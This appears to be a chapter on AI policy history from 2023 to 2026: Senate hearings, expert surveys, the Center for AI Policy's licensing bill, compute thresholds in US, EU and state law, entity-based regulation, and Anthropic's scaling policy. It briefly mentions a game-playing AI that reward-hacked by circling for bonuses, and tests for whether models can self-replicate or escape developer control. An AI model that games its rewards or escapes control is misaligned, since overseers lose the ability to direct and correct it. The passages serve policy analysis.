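Altman also wanted "specific tests" before deployment. He named one, which would check whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control, and offered to send Kennedy's office a longer list. He did not say what result would count as a pass.

Marcus modelled his safety review on how the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But a drug company tests a medicine for a particular illness, and a general-purpose model has no single use to weigh its harms against. Marcus admitted that he was no expert on agencies, and said that science did not yet have the tools to detect and label misinformation. Montgomery's proposal avoided the problem by regulating uses, as the European Union's draft AI Act did. Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud,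 so it would be hard to write a law that separates the uses in advance.

The senators also disagreed. Lindsey Graham wanted an agency that could issue and withdraw licences, and Peter Welch had already introduced a bill for a digital commission. Hawley, a Republican like Graham, thought companies usually captured their regulators, and proposed letting injured people sue. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that if Congress created ten agencies without money and scientists, the companies would still "run circles around them".

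Few of the senators were thinking mainly about extinction. Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 statement about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. The dangers Hawley listed were job losses, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to elections. Near the end, Altman remarked that they had spent most of the time on current risks. The senators wanted to regulate AI, but many were trying to solve a different problem from the one that had worried Flynn and Muehlhauser.

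### What the experts agreed on

GovAI's survey of experts on company practices closed eight days before the hearing. Schuett and colleagues report in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) that 98% of respondents agreed that leading laboratories should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict how people use powerful models, and hire outsiders to probe those models for weaknesses. The survey had only 51 respondents, so 98% is all but one. Only 4.5% of ratings across all 50 statements expressed disagreement.

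The experts rated statements such as "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". Someone can agree with that and still oppose a law requiring it. The statement leaves out who may conduct the audit and whether a bad result blocks release. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement, and note that they did not say when laboratories should adopt each practice.

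Support was weaker for measures that involved the government. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), outside audits averaged 1.8, registering large training runs with a state body 1.1, and notifying a state body before deployment 0.9. Respondents from AI companies agreed with the list as a whole more than academics did, but they averaged only 0.5 on notifying the state, compared with 1.5 for academics. That gap was not statistically significant, and notifying rival laboratories scored even lower, at 0.4, so distrust of government cannot fully explain the weaker support. The researchers had chosen people with a record in AGI safety and governance, which left out most of those who would fight a bill.

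At a workshop during the survey, participants discussed why good practices were slow to spread. A company might give up profit for safety only if its rivals did the same, and any risk it found and disclosed might be used against it in court. A law could solve the first problem by binding every company, but a badly written one could increase the legal risk of disclosure. Participants also said the field lacked agreed criteria for audits and dangerous-capability tests, which a law would need as much as a voluntary scheme would.

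### Extinction and present harms

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but no leaders of Meta. Altman had rejected the pause letter's approach two weeks earlier, but this statement was easier for a company head to sign because it contained no specific policy proposal.

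The organisers of the statement on extinction risk were not trying to draft a law. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that, according to its preamble, the statement was meant to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to "open up discussion". The Center for AI Safety also cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. The poll gave politicians a reason to act, but it did not show which law those people would support.

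Other researchers, often called the AI ethics camp, objected to all this attention to extinction. They had spent years studying discrimination by automated systems, surveillance and the treatment of workers, and they argued that the pause letter favoured speculative dangers over harms the industry was already causing. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces much of the dispute to different estimates of how likely people are to lose control of AI. Many in the safety camp expect this to become possible eventually, while many in the ethics camp consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Their values also tend to differ. The safety camp tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics camp gives priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens.

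The ethics researchers feared that talk of extinction would draw money and regulators' attention away from people AI was already harming, and suspected that it appealed to elites unlikely to suffer those harms. Safety researchers answered that their critics dismissed the risk of catastrophe without a sound argument. Bristow and colleagues stress that these descriptions are caricatures, that many people fit neither camp, and that both camps support many of the same policies.

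The disagreement matters most when someone has to define what triggers a legal duty. A compute threshold does not cover a small credit-scoring program that wrongly refuses someone a loan, and a rule about lending or hiring does not cover a dangerous model that a company is still training.

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, argue that the feud kept the two camps from uniting and helped leave technology lobbyists with less opposition. They recommend measures that both camps could support, including more expertise in government, better ways to measure AI, independent audits, incident tracking, disclosure and clear liability. Several of these were already in the Future of Life Institute's brief of April 2023, so the two camps had something to cooperate on more than a year earlier. But the pause letter's main demand was a halt to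 training, and none of these measures would settle whether a government may impose one on a company.

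## 2023 to 2025: writing bills for Congress

In May and June 2023, around the time of the Senate hearing, congressional staff were asking AI safety advocates for draft bills. Akash, who had argued with Ngo about whether concrete proposals existed, was then at the Center for AI Safety, helping to answer a government request for comments on AI accountability. He wondered what Congress would think of licences for frontier models, so he emailed congressional offices and held 50 to 70 meetings with staff. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a published conversation about these meetings, Akash and hath recount that many staffers asked to see draft legislation for the licensing scheme. Akash had a paper of more than 20 pages but no draft legislation.

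Before going, he had consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most of them had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and one prominent person told him not to go. In 2022, funders had been wary of policymakers because they feared doing harm, and that fear had not gone away.

The staffers were curious but knew little about AI, and asked what a large language model was and how many companies built the most advanced ones. About one office in ten was considering introducing AI legislation or working closely on someone else's. Other staffers found the risk of extinction plausible but were glad that somebody else was dealing with it. Akash counted about four who cared a great deal and were well placed to advance a bill. He also learned that a bill can fail at many stages, and with Democrats controlling the Senate and Republicans the House, any bill needed support from both parties.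 Even so, he wished he had brought a short draft bill, because staffers took visitors more seriously when they had one.

A commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* who had been trying to do AI policy work in Washington since 2018 agreed that staff expect outsiders to hand them a finished product, which they then rewrite or throw away. But the commenter thought Akash had overestimated Congress's openness, since offices hire many staffers for their "skill at pretending that they're listening". If so, some of the staffers who asked for a draft may have done so only to be polite.

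Another reader knew of a person who had been gaining influence in government and quit because the AI governance community had nothing to ask the government for. That reader thought the requests that appeared in 2023 came from strategy research finally producing results. A different commenter doubted this and thought people were mostly sharing ideas they already had. This commenter used "concrete" to mean "closer to bill text", or to the text of an executive order or a treaty, a standard that Muehlhauser's twelve ideas did not meet.

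The commenter also explained why such work was rare. A researcher can recommend something in a paper and then list considerations that might overturn it, but someone drafting a bill has to specify what will happen. That includes settling questions many researchers find dull, such as which agency does the job. Mistakes in a bill can also do more damage than mistakes in a paper. The commenter accepted that beginners might write flawed bills if nobody discouraged them, but thought the community had discouraged them too much.

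### The Center for AI Policy's bill

Akash later helped with drafting at the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group that started in June 2023 with four volunteers. According to Green-Lowe, a lawyer who became its executive director, none of the four had any political experience. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* says that the founders thought governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and that they wanted a law giving governments the capacity to do so.

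They did not ask Congress for a pause. Green-Lowe found that staffers stared blankly and quickly ended the meeting at the mention of one, whereas talk of mandatory safety audits led to further invitations.

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The bill was model legislation, a complete draft that an outside group offers to any lawmaker willing to introduce it. The blogger thezvi went through it section by section in *RTFB*.

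The bill would have created a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern. A system trained with less than 10^24 FLOP (a trillion trillion operations) would start in the lowest tier, with no restrictions. Above that threshold, a developer would have to register its training plan in advance and test the system every month. If the system scored 80% on any listed benchmark, it would count as high-concern, and the developer would have to stop training and report it.

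A high-concern system would need four permits, covering the hardware, the training run, possession of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and deployment. Three officials, picked at random, would score each application within 60 days. A developer denied a permit could appeal inside the agency and then go to court. Training the system without a permit would be a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison for those responsible.

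That is far more definite than anything the witnesses had told Senator Kennedy, but the bill did not state what an applicant had to achieve to get a permit. It listed factors for officials to consider, such as evidence that a system was "robustly aligned", and left the agency to decide how to score them. As thezvi pointed out, a company could therefore spend heavily on a system without knowing what would get it approved. Officials would also weigh the applicant's reputation, which might favour insiders. The agency would have had 12 months to define the highest tier and 30 months to set the requirements for deploying systems in it. The bill was vague where no reliable test existed, which fits the explanation that technical methods were missing.

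The drafters filled other gaps once they had to write the text. Congressional offices kept asking which Cabinet department would run the new office, so the drafters studied how the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security were organised. They also talked to staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards. NIST does not regulate anyone and did not want to host safety enforcement, so the drafters concluded that Commerce would need a new regulatory office. Green-Lowe says a literature review would not have told them this, because academic papers rarely record what an agency wants.

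A political professional who read the draft at thezvi's request called it "a very good v1", but thought creating a new agency was a serious mistake because an existing one would have found it easier to hire and to start enforcing the law.

Once critics had the text of CAIP's bill, they could object to particular clauses. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read, objected to its passage on the Congressional Review Act. Under that law, Congress can strike down an agency's rule, and the agency may not then issue one that is substantially the same. The bill would have treated a rule as different if one important threshold or consequence changed by 20%. So if Congress rejected a rule for models above 10^24 FLOP, the agency could have issued it again at 1.2 × 10^24. thezvi liked much of the bill but agreed that this clause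 should go.

Chilson also attacked the emergency powers. Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that they would lapse after two months without the president's approval and that Chilson had wrongly said six months, a disagreement readers can settle by checking the bill.

Redrafting could not have met every objection. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considered the whole permit system an unconstitutional "prior restraint", meaning that the government would forbid something before anyone had done it. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, also had reason to fight any version of the bill. They cannot monitor or withdraw a model once it is public, and by thezvi's count such a model would fail five of the eight considerations for deployment. Jules Robins, who supported the bill, worried instead that some of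 its checks on the agency were too strong.

*Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act (2024)*, a post from the week the draft was released, quotes a Politico report that it had no sponsors in Congress. By July the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was promoting smaller requests. Its *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) lists cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection, and acknowledges that an election year was a bad time for major legislation.

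In April 2025 the group tried again with a narrower bill, which Green-Lowe described as friendlier to Republicans. It exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training and had private auditors do the testing (Center for AI Policy, 2025). A federal office would review the audits and issue permits for deployment. The government could still block a model, so the revision did not address objections to licensing itself.

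CAIP closed later that year because it could not raise enough money. A former employee blamed both the group, for hiring too fast and lacking technical expertise, and funders, for setting a very high bar for advocacy. CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, with an average of about six full-time staff. Three offices accepted its edits to their own bills, but none of those bills passed.

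### The case that policies were "orphaned"

While CAIP was running out of money, Green-Lowe wrote a series of essays arguing that the AI safety movement had its priorities backwards. He estimated that at least three people researched US AI governance for every one who advocated a policy. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* later put the ratio at about 3.6 to one. Both estimates come from people who ran advocacy organisations and stood to gain if funders agreed, and the later essay warns readers to discount its claims for that reason.

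As a result, Green-Lowe argued, nobody turned good ideas into usable text and took them to people who could enact them. He called these ideas "orphaned" and listed eleven. To show what was missing, he contrasted two proposals. The first was a suggestion that the government "could require" owners of advanced AI chips to register their location. The second was for the Department of Energy to hire three full-time staff to collect and analyse annual reports on two named types of chip.

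Compulsory insurance would give AI developers a reason to be careful before anything went wrong, because insurers would charge careless developers more. Thomas Larsen, who co-founded CAIP, strongly favoured it, but the group never worked out how much cover a developer should have to buy.

Suppose a law requires a developer to carry $1 billion of insurance and an AI-assisted attack does $50 billion of damage. The insurer pays at most 2% of the loss, and its premium reflects only that first billion. Victims can recover the rest only if the developer can pay it. Raising the minimum to $50 billion would cover the full loss, but if no insurer will sell such a policy, the requirement effectively bans the model. The drafter also has to decide how much the developer pays before the insurer does, and whether a policy may exclude terrorism, which might be the harm that worried Congress. One enormous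 claim could also bankrupt the insurer.

Green-Lowe suggested studying how the insurance industry handles such questions and asking an actuary to price a sample policy. This is sensible advice, but actuaries work best from records of past losses, and there had been no AI catastrophes. CAIP's own 2024 bill left the new agency to decide whether to require insurance.

Chip monitoring had more research behind it. In a 2023 paper on verifying large training runs, Yonadav Shavit had worked out in useful detail how often inspectors would need to check chips. But Green-Lowe complained that nobody had settled who the inspectors would be, how much a company would be fined for breaking the rules, or who would pay for new hardware.

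A drafter could fill the first two gaps by choosing an agency and a fine. CAIP's model legislation made a modest start on tracking chips by requiring wholesalers to report if they sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter. A sales report shows who bought the chips, but not where they are a year later or what they are computing. To find that out, a government has to either visit the sites or rely on special features on the chips. Green-Lowe knew of no concrete estimate of what such features would cost or how long they would take to build. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, which CAIP endorsed, would have required export-controlled chips to have location verification within six months of the Act becoming law, though Green-Lowe admitted that it was not clear how the verification would work.

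Both examples support his complaint about unfinished work. They are weaker evidence for moving money from research to advocacy, because somebody still had to work out what the insurance and the chips would cost. He wanted a different kind of research, in which researchers chose one option and defended it.

One reader asked whether transparency requirements for AI developers were neglected too. Green-Lowe said they were less so, and pointed to three bills already before Congress. None of the three became law, so having a drafted bill was not enough. He also conceded that telling advocates about one another's work would not unite them behind a single bill, because their organisations had different funders and principles. Hiring more advocates might therefore have produced more competing bills.

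He was less patient with the defence that research persuades eminent scientists, who then influence politicians. He replied that anyone with that plan should make a short list of scientists and go and talk to them.

### Would a finished bill have passed?

Green-Lowe believed that the movement had wasted its chance in the spring of 2023, when Congress was alarmed but advocates had neither a concrete policy nor a network to promote one. Congress's handling of its own ideas makes this less certain.

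In September 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for regulating AI, which included licensing by an independent body. By the spring of 2025 they had not turned it into a bill, though they later wrote a different one on testing. Senate leaders held a series of closed forums on AI in the autumn of 2023 and published a roadmap in May 2024. A House task force published its report at the end of 2024. Neither document was binding. According to Green-Lowe, they contained no draft legislation that would seriously address existential risk, and they mentioned the subject only in two footnotes that dismissed it for lack of rigorous evidence.

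These offices were well staffed and had lawyers to draft whatever they wanted. If they had agreed on licensing, they could have drafted a bill within weeks, so the lack of one in 2023 probably reflects disagreement or low priority more than a shortage of drafters.

Some bills with a finished text and little opposition also failed. The Nucleic Acid Screening Act would have spent $5 million on ways for synthetic DNA companies to check who their customers are, so that a terrorist could not simply order a sequence designed with AI. CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing it. Green-Lowe believed the lack of other endorsements led Congress to think experts did not care, and he may be right. But bills to fund NIST's voluntary standards and computing power for academics stalled too, despite broad support. He blamed wars, fights over the House leadership, the budget and the presidential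 election. The usual explanations for the lack of AI safety law do not account for how little Congress was passing on any subject.

A bill with CAIP's ambitions would also have faced organised opposition. By Green-Lowe's count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed a total of 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. Most worked on other issues, but he thought it certain that at least one would notice an AI safety bill. To people who feared that early advocacy would provoke opponents, he replied that opponents would appear whenever a bill was introduced. By the same reasoning, a draft ready in 2023 would have met that opposition sooner.

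Senator Mitt Romney's proposal was the closest Congress came to CAIP's approach in these years. In April 2024 Romney and three other senators, from both parties, published a two-page framework, and in December they turned it into the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. *New Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Create Federal AI Safety Office* reports that the bill would have set up a review office in the Commerce Department under a Senate-confirmed official. Developers would have had to assess their systems for extreme risks, and the office would have had 90 days to examine their safeguards.

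CAIP's drafters had also settled on Commerce. But Romney's bill dealt only with people misusing AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and left out the danger that AI systems might pursue goals of their own. The narrower scope let senators who disagreed about that danger support the same text. But they introduced it in the last weeks of the session, and it lapsed when the new Congress met in January. A ready-made draft might have shortened the eight months between the framework and the bill, but the senators would still have been asking for votes in an election year.

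## Deciding which models the law covers, 2023 to 2026

Sam Altman suggested a compute threshold to senators in May 2023 but named no amount. That October, President Biden's executive order on AI singled out models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25, and California, New York and Illinois have since adopted 10^26, although nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at either figure.

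### Why drafters chose compute

Drafters needed a stand-in for danger that a company could measure before testing its model.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why compute looked like the best basis for deciding which models to regulate. The general performance of large models improves predictably as developers use more compute. Compute is also easier to track than data, algorithms and finished models, which are easy to copy. A large training run may need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make, in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Developers can measure and report how much compute they use, and an inspector can, at least in principle, check the report against their hardware.

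A developer can estimate the figure on paper before training starts. The usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how the parameters should change takes about four more per parameter.

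Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 3.6 times the European threshold but only a little over a third of the American one. To reach 10^26 FLOP with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is close to this example, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

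The formula covers the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages need separate accounting, and so do models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

### What happened to a model above the line

The US executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) required developers to report to the federal government if training a model took more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their training plans, their protection of the model against theft and the results of its safety tests, but they did not need permission to proceed or have to pass any test. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a small model that specialises in biology might still help someone make a pathogen. These thresholds were meant to apply only until the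 Commerce Department wrote its own definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept using the 10^26 threshold.

The EU's threshold has heavier consequences. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will (*Art. 52 AI Act*, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, examine models and order changes. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

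The EU's threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer may contest by trying to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and says in its guidance that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The US order had no such procedure, so it was simpler to apply but more prone to error.

The harm from a badly set threshold depends on the duty it triggers. Under the US order, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have had to file some paperwork. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, which included permit requirements and prison sentences, the same mistake could have stopped a project.

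### How many models are above each line

Outsiders have to estimate training compute, because many developers don't publish the size of their models or training data. In a list that runs to about mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had a numerical estimate above 10^26, and eight had no numerical estimate. Epoch AI inferred some models' compute from their benchmark scores, and its tests of that method showed an average error of a factor of 2.2, which is enough to put a model near a threshold on the wrong side of it.

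Both groups have grown since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave central projections of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80, and 235 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. These projections leave out most modified versions of existing models, so a law that counted each version separately would cover more.

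The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP now covers models well behind the frontier. GPT-4, the benchmark in the 2023 pause letter, exceeds it with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. In autumn 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the same threshold in a bill drafted by Anthropic and circulating in Congress. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times more, and that the rule would burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories.

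Sacks is right about the distance, but some models trained with 10^25 FLOP may still be harmful, because the same amount of compute now produces a more capable model than it used to.

### When a proxy stops working

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), calls this kind of problem governance misspecification, which occurs when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. The term comes from AI research. In one example from 2016, researchers at OpenAI wanted a program to win a boat race in a video game but rewarded it for scoring points. The program learned to score more by going in circles, crashing into other boats and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly.

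An imperfect proxy can still be worth using. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police find it much easier to apply than "drive safely". Problems start when the proxy becomes a poor measure of what the rule is meant to control.

US export controls on supercomputers show how this can happen with a measure of computing power. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Commercial computers soon caught up, and the government raised the threshold six times, to 85 billion by the end of 2000, more than 400 times the original. By then engineers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Buyers could get around any limit by buying enough machines below it, so raising the threshold no longer helped.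 The government kept using the measure until 2006.

Updating the compute threshold works only while dangerous models take more compute to train than harmless ones. That pattern has begun to weaken in several ways.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, and compute keeps getting cheaper. The Institute for Law & AI cites a simple image-classification task for which the cost of training fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. If training methods become ten times more efficient, a developer can get from 10^25 FLOP what used to take 10^26. A law with a 10^26 FLOP threshold would then miss the new model but still cover an equally capable older one. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more developers with unremarkable models cross the threshold. The law becomes both too broad and too narrow, and changing the threshold can't fix both problems.

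In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability. By the formula, training a small model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds even if the large model took 10^27. New York's law at first covered distilled models, but legislators replaced that provision with California's wording in March 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

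In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers. It usually does better when given longer to think, although its training compute hasn't changed. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that OpenAI's smaller o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding within months. Epoch AI thinks the mini models were probably below even the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. A training-compute threshold also ignores how many copies run together, so a hundred small models sharing a task are each assessed separately.

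**Continued training.** A developer can take an existing model, possibly another company's, and train it further. Lawmakers then have to decide whose compute counts. California's SB 1047 set a threshold of $10 million for the cost of the extra training. The state's later law, SB 53, adds the compute from later training to that of the original run, according to the definitions in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

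SB 53's definitions leave a gap when one company builds on another's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes it, and a second company trains it further with 2 × 10^25. Training the resulting model took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total, so it counts as a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. On a plain reading, neither company qualifies, so the frontier model has no frontier developer. The drafters may have wanted to spare people who only adapt other people's models, which is reasonable when the adaptation is small.

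Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether the total should include compute spent on generating artificial training data, or on a training run that failed and had to restart. They ask whether the law should cover a model that needs less compute because it uses a more efficient design discovered by a covered model. They think each question has several defensible answers. They worry that a statute must pick one, that different states may pick differently, and that companies will count their compute in ways that keep them just below the threshold.

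Nvidia has already changed its products to stay within a regulatory limit. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the company modified two of its chips to comply and sold them there. A year later, the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to the modified chips.

These examples are only limited evidence against the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the most powerful models of the next few years are likely to exceed any threshold legislators set today, and judging by Sacks's figure of 10^27, they seem to have done so already. For now, the thresholds still cover the leading models. They are worse at covering small, cheap models that are nearly as good, which matters most to people who fear misuse by someone with few resources.

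### Measuring capability instead

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must favour simple tests that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. These are sensible standards for judging any replacement definition, but the department must also weigh how well the definitions keep up with the technology.

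A capability test comes closest to the law's purpose. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct CAISI, the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. A distilled model would then face the same rules as the larger model it was distilled from if both could do the same things. The think tank considers the AI Act a start, since it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models.

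But that comparison measures a model's rank, and danger doesn't necessarily depend on it. If every leading model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, an average one among them would be dangerous too.

The larger difficulty is that capability cannot be measured directly before training, whether by perplexity (how well a model predicts text) or anything else, so a developer can only forecast it. Dangerous abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. And if finding a dangerous capability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because the public depends on AI companies for most of what it knows about their models.

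This supports the explanation that technical methods were missing. Nobody had a capability test good enough to decide who the law covers, so drafters kept a measure they knew was rough. This also suggests why disagreement about the facts makes the choice harder. A compute threshold can be acceptable for years to someone who expects danger mainly from the largest models, but not to someone who expects the danger to spread quickly to small ones.

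### Measuring money

Drafters can also define covered models by what they cost to train. Legislators added a $100 million floor to SB 1047's compute threshold, and New York's bill initially had a similar one. A cost floor keeps small developers exempt as compute gets cheaper, but it can also exempt the models that worried legislators. If the price of compute halves every two years, a training run that costs $120 million today will cost $60 million in two years, and an equally capable model will fall below the floor.

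Company revenue is easier for an outsider to check, and developers know it before they start training a model. SB 53 applies its strictest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold exempts start-ups, but also any laboratory that has raised billions from investors and has nothing to sell yet.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and regulate the company instead of the model, which they call entity-based regulation. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion, a figure they offer only as an illustration, on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. American law already regulates many banks and insurers this way, because their products change quickly and a failure in the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. Medicines change much less after they leave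 the factory, so regulators can approve them one product at a time.

The main advantage of an entity-based law, which regulates companies rather than individual models, is that much less depends on where one model ends and another begins. Developers constantly adjust models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a law that requires a report for each new model has to define how large a change makes a model new. Under an entity-based law, a company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it has found in its systems, and report major decisions in between.

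The law could also cover dangers that aren't specific to one model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety. A company might use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets, and the risk would depend partly on what else the company connected the model to.

A spending threshold has some of the same problems as a compute threshold. The sample text defines the relevant research partly by its aim of producing reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company with other businesses would have to decide which engineers' salaries count. But accountants and courts have long experience with disputes about spending, and hardly any with disputes about FLOP. A company might also split its research among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion, but that problem is familiar too. Ball and Ramakrishnan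 note that banking regulators already have tests for companies under common control, and expect evasion to be obvious among so few firms.

An entity-based rule might also satisfy Sacks. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as writing in October 2026 that some ideas in Anthropic's draft could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies". A $1 billion spending threshold would roughly impose that limit. If he still opposed a bill with that spending threshold, his main objection was probably not to the compute threshold.

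Drafters can also combine tests. A law could cover any company with a model above 10^26 FLOP, then regulate everything risky the company does. A proposed ballot measure in California, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists compute alongside a company's valuation, capital, research spending, revenue and number of AI staff, and adds a requirement about what its systems can do. An extra test may bring in companies the others miss if the law joins the tests with "or", or exempt some companies if it joins them with "and".

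Tests based on a company's size don't cover dangerous models from small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if such models become common. Strict controls on who may possess or use them would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest investing heavily in protecting infrastructure against attack.

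California's legislators put off the same problem. They wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In November 2026 the state published recommendations for baseline safety standards that all AI companies must follow (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Such standards would not need a compute threshold, but small developers would also have to comply.

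## Company safety policies as a model for rules, 2023 to 2026

Some AI companies wrote capability rules for themselves while lawmakers were looking for a capability test precise enough for a statute. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, four months after Senator Kennedy asked witnesses to name specific rules. It was an early example of a safety framework, a developer's written policy for assessing severe risks and responding when they rise.

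The policy was built around an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a specified capability, the company will apply specified safeguards or halt. Muehlhauser and his colleagues had been stuck on whether AI progress should be faster or slower. An if-then commitment partly avoids that question, because people who expect dangerous models next year can accept it, and so can people who expect them in 2060 and therefore think it will impose no restrictions for decades.

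### The 2023 policy step by step

The first step is to name a capability that would call for stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2023) named two. A model would have the first if access to it substantially increased the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with access to search engines and textbooks. By a catastrophe, Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would have the second if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

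Next, the company has to choose an evaluation and decide what result counts as reaching the threshold. For self-replication, Anthropic listed a set of tasks and set the threshold at a 50% success rate across them. A model also met the threshold if it could reach that rate after improvements costing less than 1% of its training budget, because a thief could probably remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests for less than that. Anthropic set no such number for biological weapons. It was still developing tests with outside experts, and admitted that the tests were "fundamentally difficult" and that people disagreed about the threats.

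A developer also has to test often enough to notice the danger in time. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and at least every three months. Unlike a statutory threshold in FLOP, effective compute counts better training methods as extra computation. Anthropic intended the warning test to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger.

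Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so that the warning test triggers at 100. If the model shows no warning signs at 99 units, the next test comes by 396, which is still below 600. If Anthropic tested only after every tenfold increase, the next test could come at 990, when the model would already be dangerous.

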